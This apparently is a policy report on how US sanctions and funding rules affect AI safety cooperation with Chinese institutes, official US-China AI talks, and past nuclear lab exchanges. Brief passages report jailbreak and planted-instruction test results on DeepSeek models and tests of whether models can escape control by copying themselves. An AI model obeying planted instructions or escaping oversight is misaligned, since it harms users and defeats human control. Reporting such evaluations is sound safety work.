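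An episode from 2019 is more relevant to BAAI and Peng Cheng. After the US put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers, and the China Computer Federation protested then too. The Commerce Department resolved the matter by clarifying that the export rules don't control peer review. A conference that excluded BAAI's reviewers today because BAAI is on the Entity List would repeat IEEE's mistake.

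The lists are easy to confuse. Tang described the original NeurIPS rule as covering only the SDN list, and an AI-generated summary beside Caixin's article wrongly put Huawei on that list. University administrators who must decide quickly whether to accept a visitor from Beijing may well make a similar mistake, and refusing is safer for them.

Researchers also avoid activities the law allows. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," a computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China. His research is public, but he is careful with Chinese colleagues because he doesn't want to attract scrutiny. Ren Mengye, a New York University computer scientist and a communications chair for NeurIPS 2025, told the magazine that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university.

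### Chinese leverage and its limits

NeurIPS depends heavily on Chinese researchers. The organisation AI World analysed every paper accepted in 2025 (Praas, Spanz et al., 2025) and, according to The Wire China's account, found that China had overtaken the US in papers presented that year and Tsinghua had replaced Google as the largest contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions at 12 to 15 per cent of accepted papers, which is probably too low. At ICLR, a similar conference, Chinese institutions made up about 40 per cent of author affiliations on poster papers in April 2026, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026).

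Refusing to review may have been a stronger threat than withholding papers. If NeurIPS receives fewer papers, it can accept a larger share of them, but if it loses reviewers, the quality of its decisions suffers. It used more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025. Chinese institutions also had little formal say in the matter, because the foundation's public list of board members that year included nobody from a mainland institution.

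The boycott probably sped up the reversal, but it wasn't the only reason. Researchers outside China objected too. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called the original policy "pointless and self-destructive". NeurIPS could also reverse course easily, since the law didn't require the part of the policy it dropped, and it kept the ban on bodies on the SDN list. Chinese pressure can therefore get an American organisation to drop restrictions that the law doesn't require, but this case doesn't show that it can achieve more than that. BAAI has less leverage if it wants an unpublished American safety test, because the sender would need a licence from the Commerce Department, and boycotting the sender's university wouldn't change that.

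CAST kept its measures in place after the apology, so it was now discouraging participation that NeurIPS allowed. However, it would still recognise the influence of a NeurIPS paper if a Chinese scientific society had evaluated it. A Chinese scientist who had served as a senior reviewer told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. CAST and other national bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

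The boycott may have had limited effects. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's web page *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* lists NeurIPS 2026 in the computer federation's top category. This suggests that the federation didn't carry out its threat, although the page may be out of date. A low rating wouldn't necessarily keep Chinese researchers away. The federation downgraded another AI conference, IJCAI, from its A category to B in the months before the August 2026 meeting. IJCAI still received more than 4,000 Chinese papers, over 60 per cent of its total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*.

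Senior Chinese scientists are still taking part in NeurIPS. Liu Tieyan, the head of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, is due to speak in Sydney on 8 December 2026. He is the first serving scholar from a mainland university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). The organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. NeurIPS (2026) also reported 477 workshop proposals from all countries, well up on 2025, but this total could hide a fall in proposals from China. Comparing the number of papers from mainland institutions in 2025 and 2026 would be a better test of the boycott.

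### Michigan and Shanghai Jiao Tong

The University of Michigan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran a joint institute in Shanghai that trained scientists and engineers and funded biomedical and energy research. Members of Congress had raised security concerns about it (apicciano, *University of Michigan ends 20-year partnership in China!*). On 31 October 2024, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, urged Michigan to close it. The Georgia Institute of Technology had withdrawn from a joint institute with Tianjin University that September, and the University of California, Berkeley was giving up its share of a research hub it had launched with Tsinghua.

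Moolenaar argued that Shanghai Jiao Tong housed three defence laboratories and that researchers at the joint institute had helped China's military. His examples included research on solid rocket fuel, corrosion protection for military aircraft, and CT scans to find flaws in military equipment. He added that US authorities had charged five students from the institute with concealing an unauthorised visit to a military training site in Michigan.

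Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. For the work on corrosion, Moolenaar cited a fuel-cell paper by students at the institute and two professors, one of whom had won a defence award for separate work on corrosion. For the work on CT scans, he cited a paper on low-dose scanning from a medical imaging journal. The rocket fuel example is stronger, because the paper simulated how propellants burn and appeared in a journal on explosives and propellants. The case against Shanghai Jiao Tong as a whole is also stronger than the case against the joint institute, since the university has won military AI contracts.

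Michigan announced on 10 January 2025, ten weeks after Moolenaar's request, that it would end the partnership. AsAmNews' *University of Michigan ends partnership with Chinese university* (2025) reports that the university published the decision on its website and in a letter to Moolenaar. The Pentagon didn't add Shanghai Jiao Tong to its Section 1286 list until 2026, so Michigan acted before the list's funding restrictions applied. The university may have found the security case convincing, but it also had good reason to avoid a long dispute with Congress, which controls much of the money for American research.

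Contact didn't stop immediately after Michigan's withdrawal. The UM-SJTU Joint Institute hosted Michigan students for a week-long course on sustainability in March 2025. It also announced a partnership with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, whose president visited that May, according to the UM-SJTU Joint Institute (2025). Shanghai Jiao Tong lost an American partner but remained connected to foreign universities. If the withdrawal was meant to deny it foreign engineering expertise, it achieved less than it first appears, though it did stop Michigan from contributing through the institute.

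This case helps show how an American university responds to pressure from Congress. It is much less useful for understanding AI safety, because the joint institute mainly did engineering and none of the research at issue was about making AI safer.

### Limits on research money

The Section 1286 list blocks Pentagon funding for joint research with the institutions on it. The list once focused on the "Seven Sons" universities and PLA academies, but it expanded to cover Chinese civilian universities in 2025, according to Kharon. The Pentagon added Shanghai Jiao Tong in 2026. Kharon had found that a national laboratory at the university worked on hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles, while the university had joint institutes with American universities. At least five of Shanghai Jiao Tong's schools hold licences recognising their contribution to "military quality" research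 and products. China's commerce ministry accused the US of "weaponizing" scientific cooperation.

These are serious reasons to avoid the laboratory that works on missiles. But the Pentagon listed all of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so the funding ban treats an AI safety expert there the same as a missile engineer. Because the ban covers everyone a funded university employs, a university with many Pentagon grants may find it easier to discourage all joint work with Shanghai Jiao Tong than to check who pays for each project.

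In 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SAFE Research Act as part of its annual defence bill. The act would have applied to federal science funding generally and counted researchers' past collaborations against them, but Congress left it out of the final defence law that December.

Britain and the EU rely more on checking individual cases. Britain requires many foreign researchers and postgraduate students to get clearance before working in sensitive fields, and a government team advises universities on risky partnerships. In May 2024 EU governments adopted a recommendation that universities and funders assess the security risks of international research, whatever the partner's country. Such checks can distinguish a paper on AI safety from one on missile guidance, which a ban on a whole university can't do. But they need staff who understand both the research and the Chinese partner,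 and small universities may lack such staff.

### Joint papers were already becoming less common

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US-Chinese collaboration on AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. The US didn't list Peng Cheng or BAAI until 2025, so those listings can't have started the decline, though they may have added to it.

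There were several other causes by then. The first Trump administration's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage and made many of them wary of contact with China. The US also restricted visas for Chinese scientists, and the pandemic soon stopped most travel. The professor at the American public university told The Wire China that he now finds it very hard to attract any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

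China's growth as a scientific power also makes the trend hard to interpret. The share of papers with both American and Chinese authors can fall even if their number stays the same, because Chinese scientists are publishing more with one another. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science, published about 40,000 articles in 2025, and 40 per cent had a corresponding author based in China, double the 2020 level. Scientists in Beijing have more good colleagues nearby than they had ten years ago, and might write fewer papers with Americans even if relations between the two governments were excellent.

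American and Chinese institutions still collaborate on AI research. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reports that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in December 2025, about 3 per cent, had authors from institutions in both countries. The conference took place months after the US had listed both BAAI and Peng Cheng. A single year's figure can't show whether the listings reduced the number of joint papers, and this one includes every kind of AI research.

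Conference attendance is also a poor measure of the lists' effects. At IJCAI in Bremen in August 2026, China had the most registrations of any country, with 669 people or 26 per cent of the total, but 雷峰网's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants in the halls. An Bo, a senior organiser, said the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused visas to many of the Chinese registrants, so the American lists probably did not cause the low turnout.

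### Has safety research suffered?

One way to test whether the US listing of BAAI in March 2025 reduced foreign collaboration is to count the foreign co-authors on its safety papers before and after that date, and do the same for Shanghai AI Lab, which was not in that round of listings. A fall at both institutes would more likely be due to wider tension, while a fall only at BAAI would point to the listing. Papers take months to write, so the count should leave out those nearly finished when BAAI was listed. Even then, each institute publishes so few safety papers that one well-connected scientist changing jobs could noticeably affect the result.

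BAAI's annual conference, held in June, offers a second comparison. The organisers probably invited many of the 2025 speakers before the listing in late March, so the 2026 programme would be more informative. A count should also separate people who travelled to Beijing from those who spoke by video, because a video talk is a much smaller commitment for a speaker and involves none of the private conversations possible at a conference.

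Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton still spoke at BAAI's June 2025 conference, about ten weeks after the US listed the institute. Both work in Canada, however, so their participation is weak evidence of how Americans who depend on Pentagon grants would respond to the listing.

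## Effects on official dialogues and evaluation exchanges

In October 2024, IAPS advised foreign AI safety institutes looking for Chinese partners to approach CAICT about testing AI models, and Shanghai AI Lab about testing and technical research. Two years later, there is no public evidence that any foreign government institute exchanges unpublished tests or results with either of them. Talks between governments have gone further, with the US and China holding their first AI dialogue in two years in September 2026. The US wants to use these talks to compare ways of testing models, but economic officials have led the Chinese side, and no Chinese institute appears as a participant in any public account. The institutes mostly take part in unofficial talks and scientific panels, where participants cannot make commitments for their governments.

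### The 2024 search for Chinese counterparts

IAPS looked for Chinese counterparts to AI safety institutes in English-language reports, Chinese search results and Chinese government websites. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a body qualified if it had close government ties and worked on technical safety research, standards or cooperation. IAPS considered five bodies most promising: CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and TC260, a committee of China's national standards body. It recommended BAAI and the Tsinghua institute for international cooperation.

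IAPS warned that the list was not a blanket approval, because some kinds of cooperation might do more harm than good. It had looked for institutions that did relevant work, not for those that could keep information confidential.

IAPS advised caution about two bodies that could have been very useful. Peng Cheng Laboratory has a cyber range that might make it a good place to test how well AI models can hack, but IAPS pointed to its formal collaboration with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. That collaboration is firmer evidence of a defence link than the reported belief that the PLA practises on the range. The second body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, regulates the internet and can keep an AI product off the Chinese market, but IAPS considered it an undesirable partner because it also runs online censorship.

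Shanghai AI Lab had ties to SenseTime, which the US has sanctioned over surveillance in Xinjiang. SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, directed the laboratory until his death in late 2023. Some people worked for both organizations, though IAPS did not measure how many. The laboratory's record may reassure a partner who worries mainly about the PLA, but one who worries about police surveillance has more reason to ask about the SenseTime connection.

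### The network of AI safety institutes

China was not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes when the network first met in November 2024, and it does not appear to have joined since. The members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

China's absence in 2024 is easy to explain without defence links, because it had no AI safety institute to send. That explanation weakened in February 2025, when CnAISDA launched. Singer and colleagues called its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI. But CnAISDA doesn't test models, so it would bring less to a network of testers than CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab could.

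The network's members do practical work together. In one exercise led by Singapore, they tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin. Chinese testers could have helped, and the exercise needed no dangerous material about weapons or hacking.

Britain, Singapore and the EU have all had some contact with Chinese experts or officials:

- **Britain** invited China to its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences attended. Zeng Yi of the academy's Institute of Automation then joined the advisory panel of an international scientific report on AI safety, for which the British institute provided the secretariat.
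- **Singapore** held a research conference in April 2025 that agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Scientists from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part alongside people from American companies and several countries' AI safety institutes.
- **The EU** discussed AI with China at a high-level digital dialogue in September 2023, but this was a meeting of officials.

The British case helps in judging the risks. Zeng's institute won military AI contracts in the same period, so a rule against any contact with such bodies would have kept him off the panel, even though he was advising on a public report.

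None of these contacts was an evaluation exchange. Singapore has friendlier relations with China than the US does, and it does not need a US licence to share tools that contain no American components. If it has not exchanged tests with a Chinese institute either, the US lists are probably not the only obstacle, though Singapore may worry about how the US would react.

### The UN scientific panel

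Two members of the UN's scientific panel on AI head laboratories accused of helping China's security forces. Wang Jian directs Zhejiang Lab, and Song Haitao leads SAIRI, although other accounts list Lu Jun as SAIRI's director. Wang and Song are the only Chinese members of the 40-person panel, which will publish a yearly assessment of existing research on AI's opportunities and risks.

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved all 40 members of its artificial intelligence panel, including two Americans, in a single vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US representative invoked sovereignty and called the panel and a related UN dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.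 She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. In the UN's summary of the meeting, she didn't mention the Chinese members or their employers.

Ukraine's representative expressed "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who he said had close links with Russian institutions and helped run a state-owned bank. A country worried about Zhejiang Lab or SAIRI could have objected in the same way, but the summary includes no such objection.

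So neither man lost his seat over the allegations. The 117 governments voted on the list as a whole, and members serve in a personal capacity, so the vote doesn't mean that those governments had examined the allegations and rejected them. The panel reviews existing research, so its Chinese members shouldn't gain access to secret tests. But they gain prestige, which their laboratories can use when looking for other foreign partners.

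### From Geneva to the May 2026 agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with a foreign ministry official leading the Chinese side. The talks produced no joint statement and no cooperation project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year, the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with that result. If that is right, talks that seem to achieve nothing can still help bring about a later agreement. The governments then went two years without formally discussing AI risks.

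The United States and China agreed to restart their AI talks when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had prepared for the summit in South Korea. The Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang and a vice finance minister, Liao Min, also took part, according to Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI without describing its agenda. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a term that covers terrorists and criminal hackers. He thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen.

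Scholars at Chinese universities made more specific proposals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She worried that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

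Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the US and China to exchange methods for evaluating models and for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). She insisted that the exchange be mutual, writing that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the US had defined alone. Because the US is ahead in AI and has a government body that tests the most advanced models, a formally equal exchange could easily become one where Americans set the questions and Chinese institutes answer them.

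These proposals show that some Chinese experts with access to policymakers wanted an evaluation exchange, but not that the Chinese government had agreed to one.

### The September talks and the incident channel

On 20 September 2026, He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. They mostly discussed trade but also talked about AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The foreign ministry had led the Chinese side in 2024. Placing the talks under trade gave them a senior leader and regular meetings, but trade officials would need help to discuss model testing.

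Xi Jinping visited the White House that week, and the two governments agreed on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue can also cover existing systems. The White House promised another exchange by November.

The incident channel could be valuable even between countries that distrust each other. If an AI agent developed in one country began attacking computers in the other, a quick warning might prevent retaliation against a government that had no part in the attack. Officials discussed risks such as AI agents that escape human control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026).

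The two governments have published very little about how the incident channel would work. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House didn't define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

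The staffing matters because somebody has to judge quickly whether an alert is serious. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and CAISI, the American institute, all have people who could do this. But an alert reveals something about the sender's systems, and a Chinese laboratory would almost certainly need permission from higher authorities before passing one on.

The governments also disagree about where such talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to the US but wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). The disagreement shouldn't stop them from warning each other about incidents, but it makes common testing rules less likely.

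### Did the November meeting take place?

In a speech on 10 November 2026, nine days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Such an exchange need not involve secrets, since American officials could describe methods that CAISI has already published.

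Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In China's account, reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

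Neither account mentions a separate session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue or an exchange of testing practices. The governments may have held a session without announcing it, or may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. As of early December, there is no public confirmation that the dialogue met in November, and no sign that the exchange on testing has begun. The military agreement is also vague. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

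The table shows whom public accounts name on the Chinese side.

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI | Chinese participants named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | No joint statement | A foreign ministry official |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit and preparatory talks | Agreement to start a dialogue | Xi Jinping, He Lifeng, Li Chenggang, Liao Min |
| 20 September 2026 | Trade consultations in New York | First AI dialogue under this arrangement | He Lifeng |
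| 24 September 2026 | White House summit | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Xi Jinping |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen summit | Agreement on humans in military decisions | Xi Jinping |

No institute appears in the table. Governments rarely publish full delegation lists, so a scientist from CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab could have accompanied the officials or advised them beforehand, though neither government has mentioned any such involvement.

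One reason may be that China hasn't decided which body should do this work. Asia Society found that Beijing lacked a "clearly empowered" evaluator of risks from the most advanced AI, and that the industry, science, foreign and security ministries, the PLA and CnAISDA all had some stake in the subject. The work is also divided in the US, among CAISI, the National Security Agency, the Treasury and several other bodies, and a testing process that the White House began to set up in June 2026 is voluntary. Naming CAICT as the Chinese partner would therefore require the Chinese government to settle which body is responsible, and the US government would have to do the same on its side.

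Defence links matter less in official dialogues than in university projects. The US is deliberately talking to the Chinese state and should assume that the PLA will learn of anything it says. It would make little sense to exclude a CAICT expert because he might report to the ministry that sent him.

Official talks also depend on the wider US-China relationship. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US tightened controls on advanced chips, and Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He also insisted that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which gives both governments another chance to say what became of the testing plan.

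### Talks outside government

The institutes are much easier to find in Track II dialogues. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has worked on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). By July 2024, the two had held ten rounds of talks. The talks continued despite Tsinghua's military contracts, even while the U.S. and Chinese governments weren't formally discussing AI.

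Former American security officials have held their own meetings. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff, and Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at a Pentagon AI centre, visited Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit to discuss the loss of human control over AI. Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing* describes their work there as "testing frameworks", building relationships and looking for common ground. They seem to mean trying out ideas for an agreement, so this isn't evidence that anyone tested an AI model. They planned to continue at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July. The Chinese people they met are unnamed, which may have helped them speak freely but makes it impossible to tell whether any came from an institute with defence links.

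Chinese organisations also decline meetings with Americans. In July 2026, Chinese technology companies declined to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress, according to *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The delegation arrived while the US was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. A state-backed institute might have decided differently. Still, the refusal shows that when a meeting does not take place, the Western side is not always the one that declined.

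### Testing Chinese models without China

The US can test a Chinese model without an agreement if anyone can download it. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one of the models, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

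These figures are for models that are now more than a year old, but the method still works for any model whose weights are public. CAISI didn't have to trust a Chinese institute or reveal its test questions to one.

Chinese researchers also test Western models. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI tested Chinese and Western models in seven areas of risk, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Each side can therefore read the other's published results and repeat the tests it doubts. This is a modest substitute for an evaluation exchange, and neither side has to share anything secret.

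Testing a released model without its developer's cooperation has two serious weaknesses. First, the results come after release. CAISI published its results four months after DeepSeek released R1-0528, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Bessent's plan concerned testing before release, when a developer can still fix a problem or decide to wait. Second, outsiders can run only their own tests. They can't learn which dangerous abilities the developer found in earlier versions, or whether it removed them. If a model is available only as an online service, its developer may also be able to read the test questions.

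US and Chinese tests also include political criteria. CAISI measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives it considered misleading. According to IAPS in 2024, BAAI's FlagEval platform checked whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" or harms China's national image. A model could improve its score on one of these tests by doing worse on the other.

Agreement is easier on less political subjects. FlagEval also tested whether models would help with cyberattacks or other crimes, or reveal private information, and American testers care about these risks too. In 2024 it did not test whether a model could escape human control, for example by copying itself to another computer, while the British institute was already developing such tests. BAAI would have learned more than the British institute from an exchange on this subject at the time. Chinese testing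 has probably advanced since, so a foreign institute should check what its partner can offer now before deciding that an exchange would be one-sided.

### BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab compared

If the March 2025 listing had driven foreigners away from safety dialogues with BAAI, the institute should have lost ground to Shanghai AI Lab, which was not in the same notice.

In October 2024, BAAI had much more international contact than Shanghai AI Lab. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Chris Olah of Anthropic had spoken in safety sessions at BAAI's conferences. BAAI had co-hosted the Beijing round of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and people from BAAI had signed all three joint statements the dialogues had produced. Its chief engineer, Lin Yonghua, chaired an international working group on a standard for evaluating language models. Shanghai AI Lab wanted more international contact, but IAPS found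 few examples of such contact.

The gap between Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI narrowed in 2025, mainly because the Shanghai lab gained contacts. The dialogues' July round took place in Shanghai, and the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, appeared on stage with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at the World AI Conference. BAAI still attracted Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton to its June conference, and CnAISDA had given it another way to meet foreign institutes.

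The US listing of BAAI is probably not the main reason, because the laboratory was already planning to expand its foreign contacts five months earlier. Zhou, who often speaks about severe AI risks, had also become its director by mid-2024. The Chinese government was promoting Shanghai too. At the July 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Foreign scientists who wanted to meet Chinese leaders in the field had good reason to go there, whatever they thought of BAAI.

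BAAI's move from language models to world models may also have mattered. Most foreign safety testers still work on language models and agents built from them, so some may have found they had less in common with BAAI.

The listing could still have had an effect that these examples don't show. An American government scientist might decline an invitation to Beijing and accept one to Shanghai without telling anyone why. Hinton, Bengio and Sutton are all based in Canada, so their cases are weak evidence of how Americans responded. A better comparison would use Americans invited by both institutes, including those who declined.

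Evaluation exchange seems to face obstacles beyond the Entity List. When the US listed BAAI, the licence rules that all but stop Americans from sending it an unpublished test did not extend to Shanghai AI Lab, which IAPS had already recommended for this kind of work. Yet there is no public sign that the American or British institute has sent such a test to either organisation. Removing BAAI from the list would make an exchange legal, but a foreign institute would still have to worry about Chinese intelligence law and find a partner with the authority to act on the results.

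## Earlier scientific exchanges with military laboratories

In the 1990s the US government let its nuclear weapons scientists work with Russian and Chinese laboratories that openly designed nuclear warheads. The Russian programme lasted about two decades and improved security at many nuclear sites. The Chinese one was much smaller and collapsed after about four years during a spying scandal, although no public evidence shows that it gave away a weapons secret. Both cases suggest that useful safety work with a military partner is possible, but AI testing meets only some of the conditions that made the nuclear work fairly safe.

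### Securing nuclear material in Russia

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia inherited thousands of nuclear weapons and large stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials needed for a bomb, but its weapons laboratories were short of money. American officials feared that thieves would take the material or that unpaid scientists would sell their skills abroad. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls first visiting Russia's two warhead design institutes in 1992, when he directed Los Alamos, one of three American weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and the other two, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, then began working directly with the Russians.

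Much of the work was on material protection, control and accounting, which means securing nuclear material with locks, sensors and alarms, measuring what a container holds without opening it, and keeping records that show if anything is missing. The scientists also did basic physics together, including fusion research, and found that this helped them move on to more sensitive subjects.

The two sides worked as equals. The US had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, and both had long experience of deciding what to keep secret. By the end of 2006 the US Energy Department counted 175 buildings in Russia and other countries as secured, although some had received only quick, partial improvements and there is no way to count how many thefts the work prevented.

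Hecker's article doesn't describe any leak of American weapons secrets through the Russian programme. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because he helped to start the programme and the article is mainly about China. The programme ended because relations between the governments broke down. In December 2014, months after annexing Crimea, Russia told the US it would no longer accept most American help in securing its nuclear material.

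### The exchange with China's warhead designers

The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs the country's nuclear warheads and answered to the military. Americans had visited Chinese weapons sites before any formal programme existed. In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, brought home rock samples from the Lop Nur test site. Five Americans, three of them with ties to intelligence analysis, went there in 1990. What visitors learned about the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the US estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

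The formal exchange began in July 1994, when Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official, wrote to the Energy Department asking it to arrange contacts between American and Chinese weapons scientists, according to *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998). CAEP accepted in 1995. Hecker had wanted to include basic science and weapon safety, but the State Department limited the work to arms control, nuclear material and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each country paid its own costs, whereas the US had sent money to Russia.

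*The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford critique of the accusations Congress later made, describes elaborate safeguards. A group of officials from several departments and the White House had to approve every topic. Counterintelligence officers checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, briefed American travellers and questioned them when they came home. Americans in China travelled together, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. Chinese visitors had to stay out of areas used for classified work, apart from courtesy calls at the director's office. These safeguards applied to a small programme, which at its peak employed the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

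Each side also turned down proposals that touched on its secrets. In 1996 the Americans suggested a joint study of ground vibrations from mining, which would have helped a monitoring network tell mine explosions from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might reveal how powerful those tests had been. Years earlier the Chinese had asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, electronic codes that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without permission. US officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it, a decision Agnew thought very short-sighted.

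The main achievement was a demonstration in July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body near Beijing. The Chinese supplied a vault-type room containing real nuclear material, along with the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The programme also produced a bilingual handbook and held five large workshops in its first two years. Eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours to attend one on export controls. A CAEP representative said there that the Chinese government "has to listen to us" about which nuclear technologies are critical, which suggests that the Americans' partner had some influence.

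None of this shows how much safer Chinese nuclear material became. Hecker believes American help eventually improved security at all of China's nuclear sites, partly because civilian institutes passed on what they had learned. But he writes that he isn't sure how much of this the weapons complex adopted, because the Americans lost contact with it. There are better figures for later work with civilian bodies. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, that work improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material.

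The contacts didn't slow China's weapons programme either. In October 1994 CAEP carried out a nuclear test the same week it was hosting Hecker, who knew nothing about it.

### The Cox Report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. The committee turned to the nuclear laboratories only in October, less than three months before its deadline.

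The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, which the US deploys on submarines. Much of the public evidence came from a secret Chinese document that an unknown volunteer gave the CIA in 1995. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the volunteer, but its analysts still judged that the document contained real American design information.

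The committee also alleged that Chinese scientists used exchanges to draw hints out of Americans. In one of its examples, an American on a laboratory exchange came under pressure to solve a weapons-related problem, offered an analogy instead, and immediately realised that he or she had revealed too much. The committee didn't say publicly when this happened, so it may have been during the looser contacts of the 1980s. In a better-documented case, the physicist Peter Lee pleaded guilty in 1997 to passing classified information to Chinese scientists, but he had passed it in 1985, long before the formal exchange.

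Johnston and colleagues found no evidence that the formal exchange had helped China's weapons programme. They complained that readers of the Cox Report couldn't tell what China had stolen, what it had found in open publications and what it had developed itself. They also caught plain mistakes, such as the committee's claim that the US had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three kinds. Marco Di Capua, who wrote the chapter on the exchange, had handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, so the critics weren't all neutral. The classified version of the Cox Report may contain evidence they couldn't discuss.

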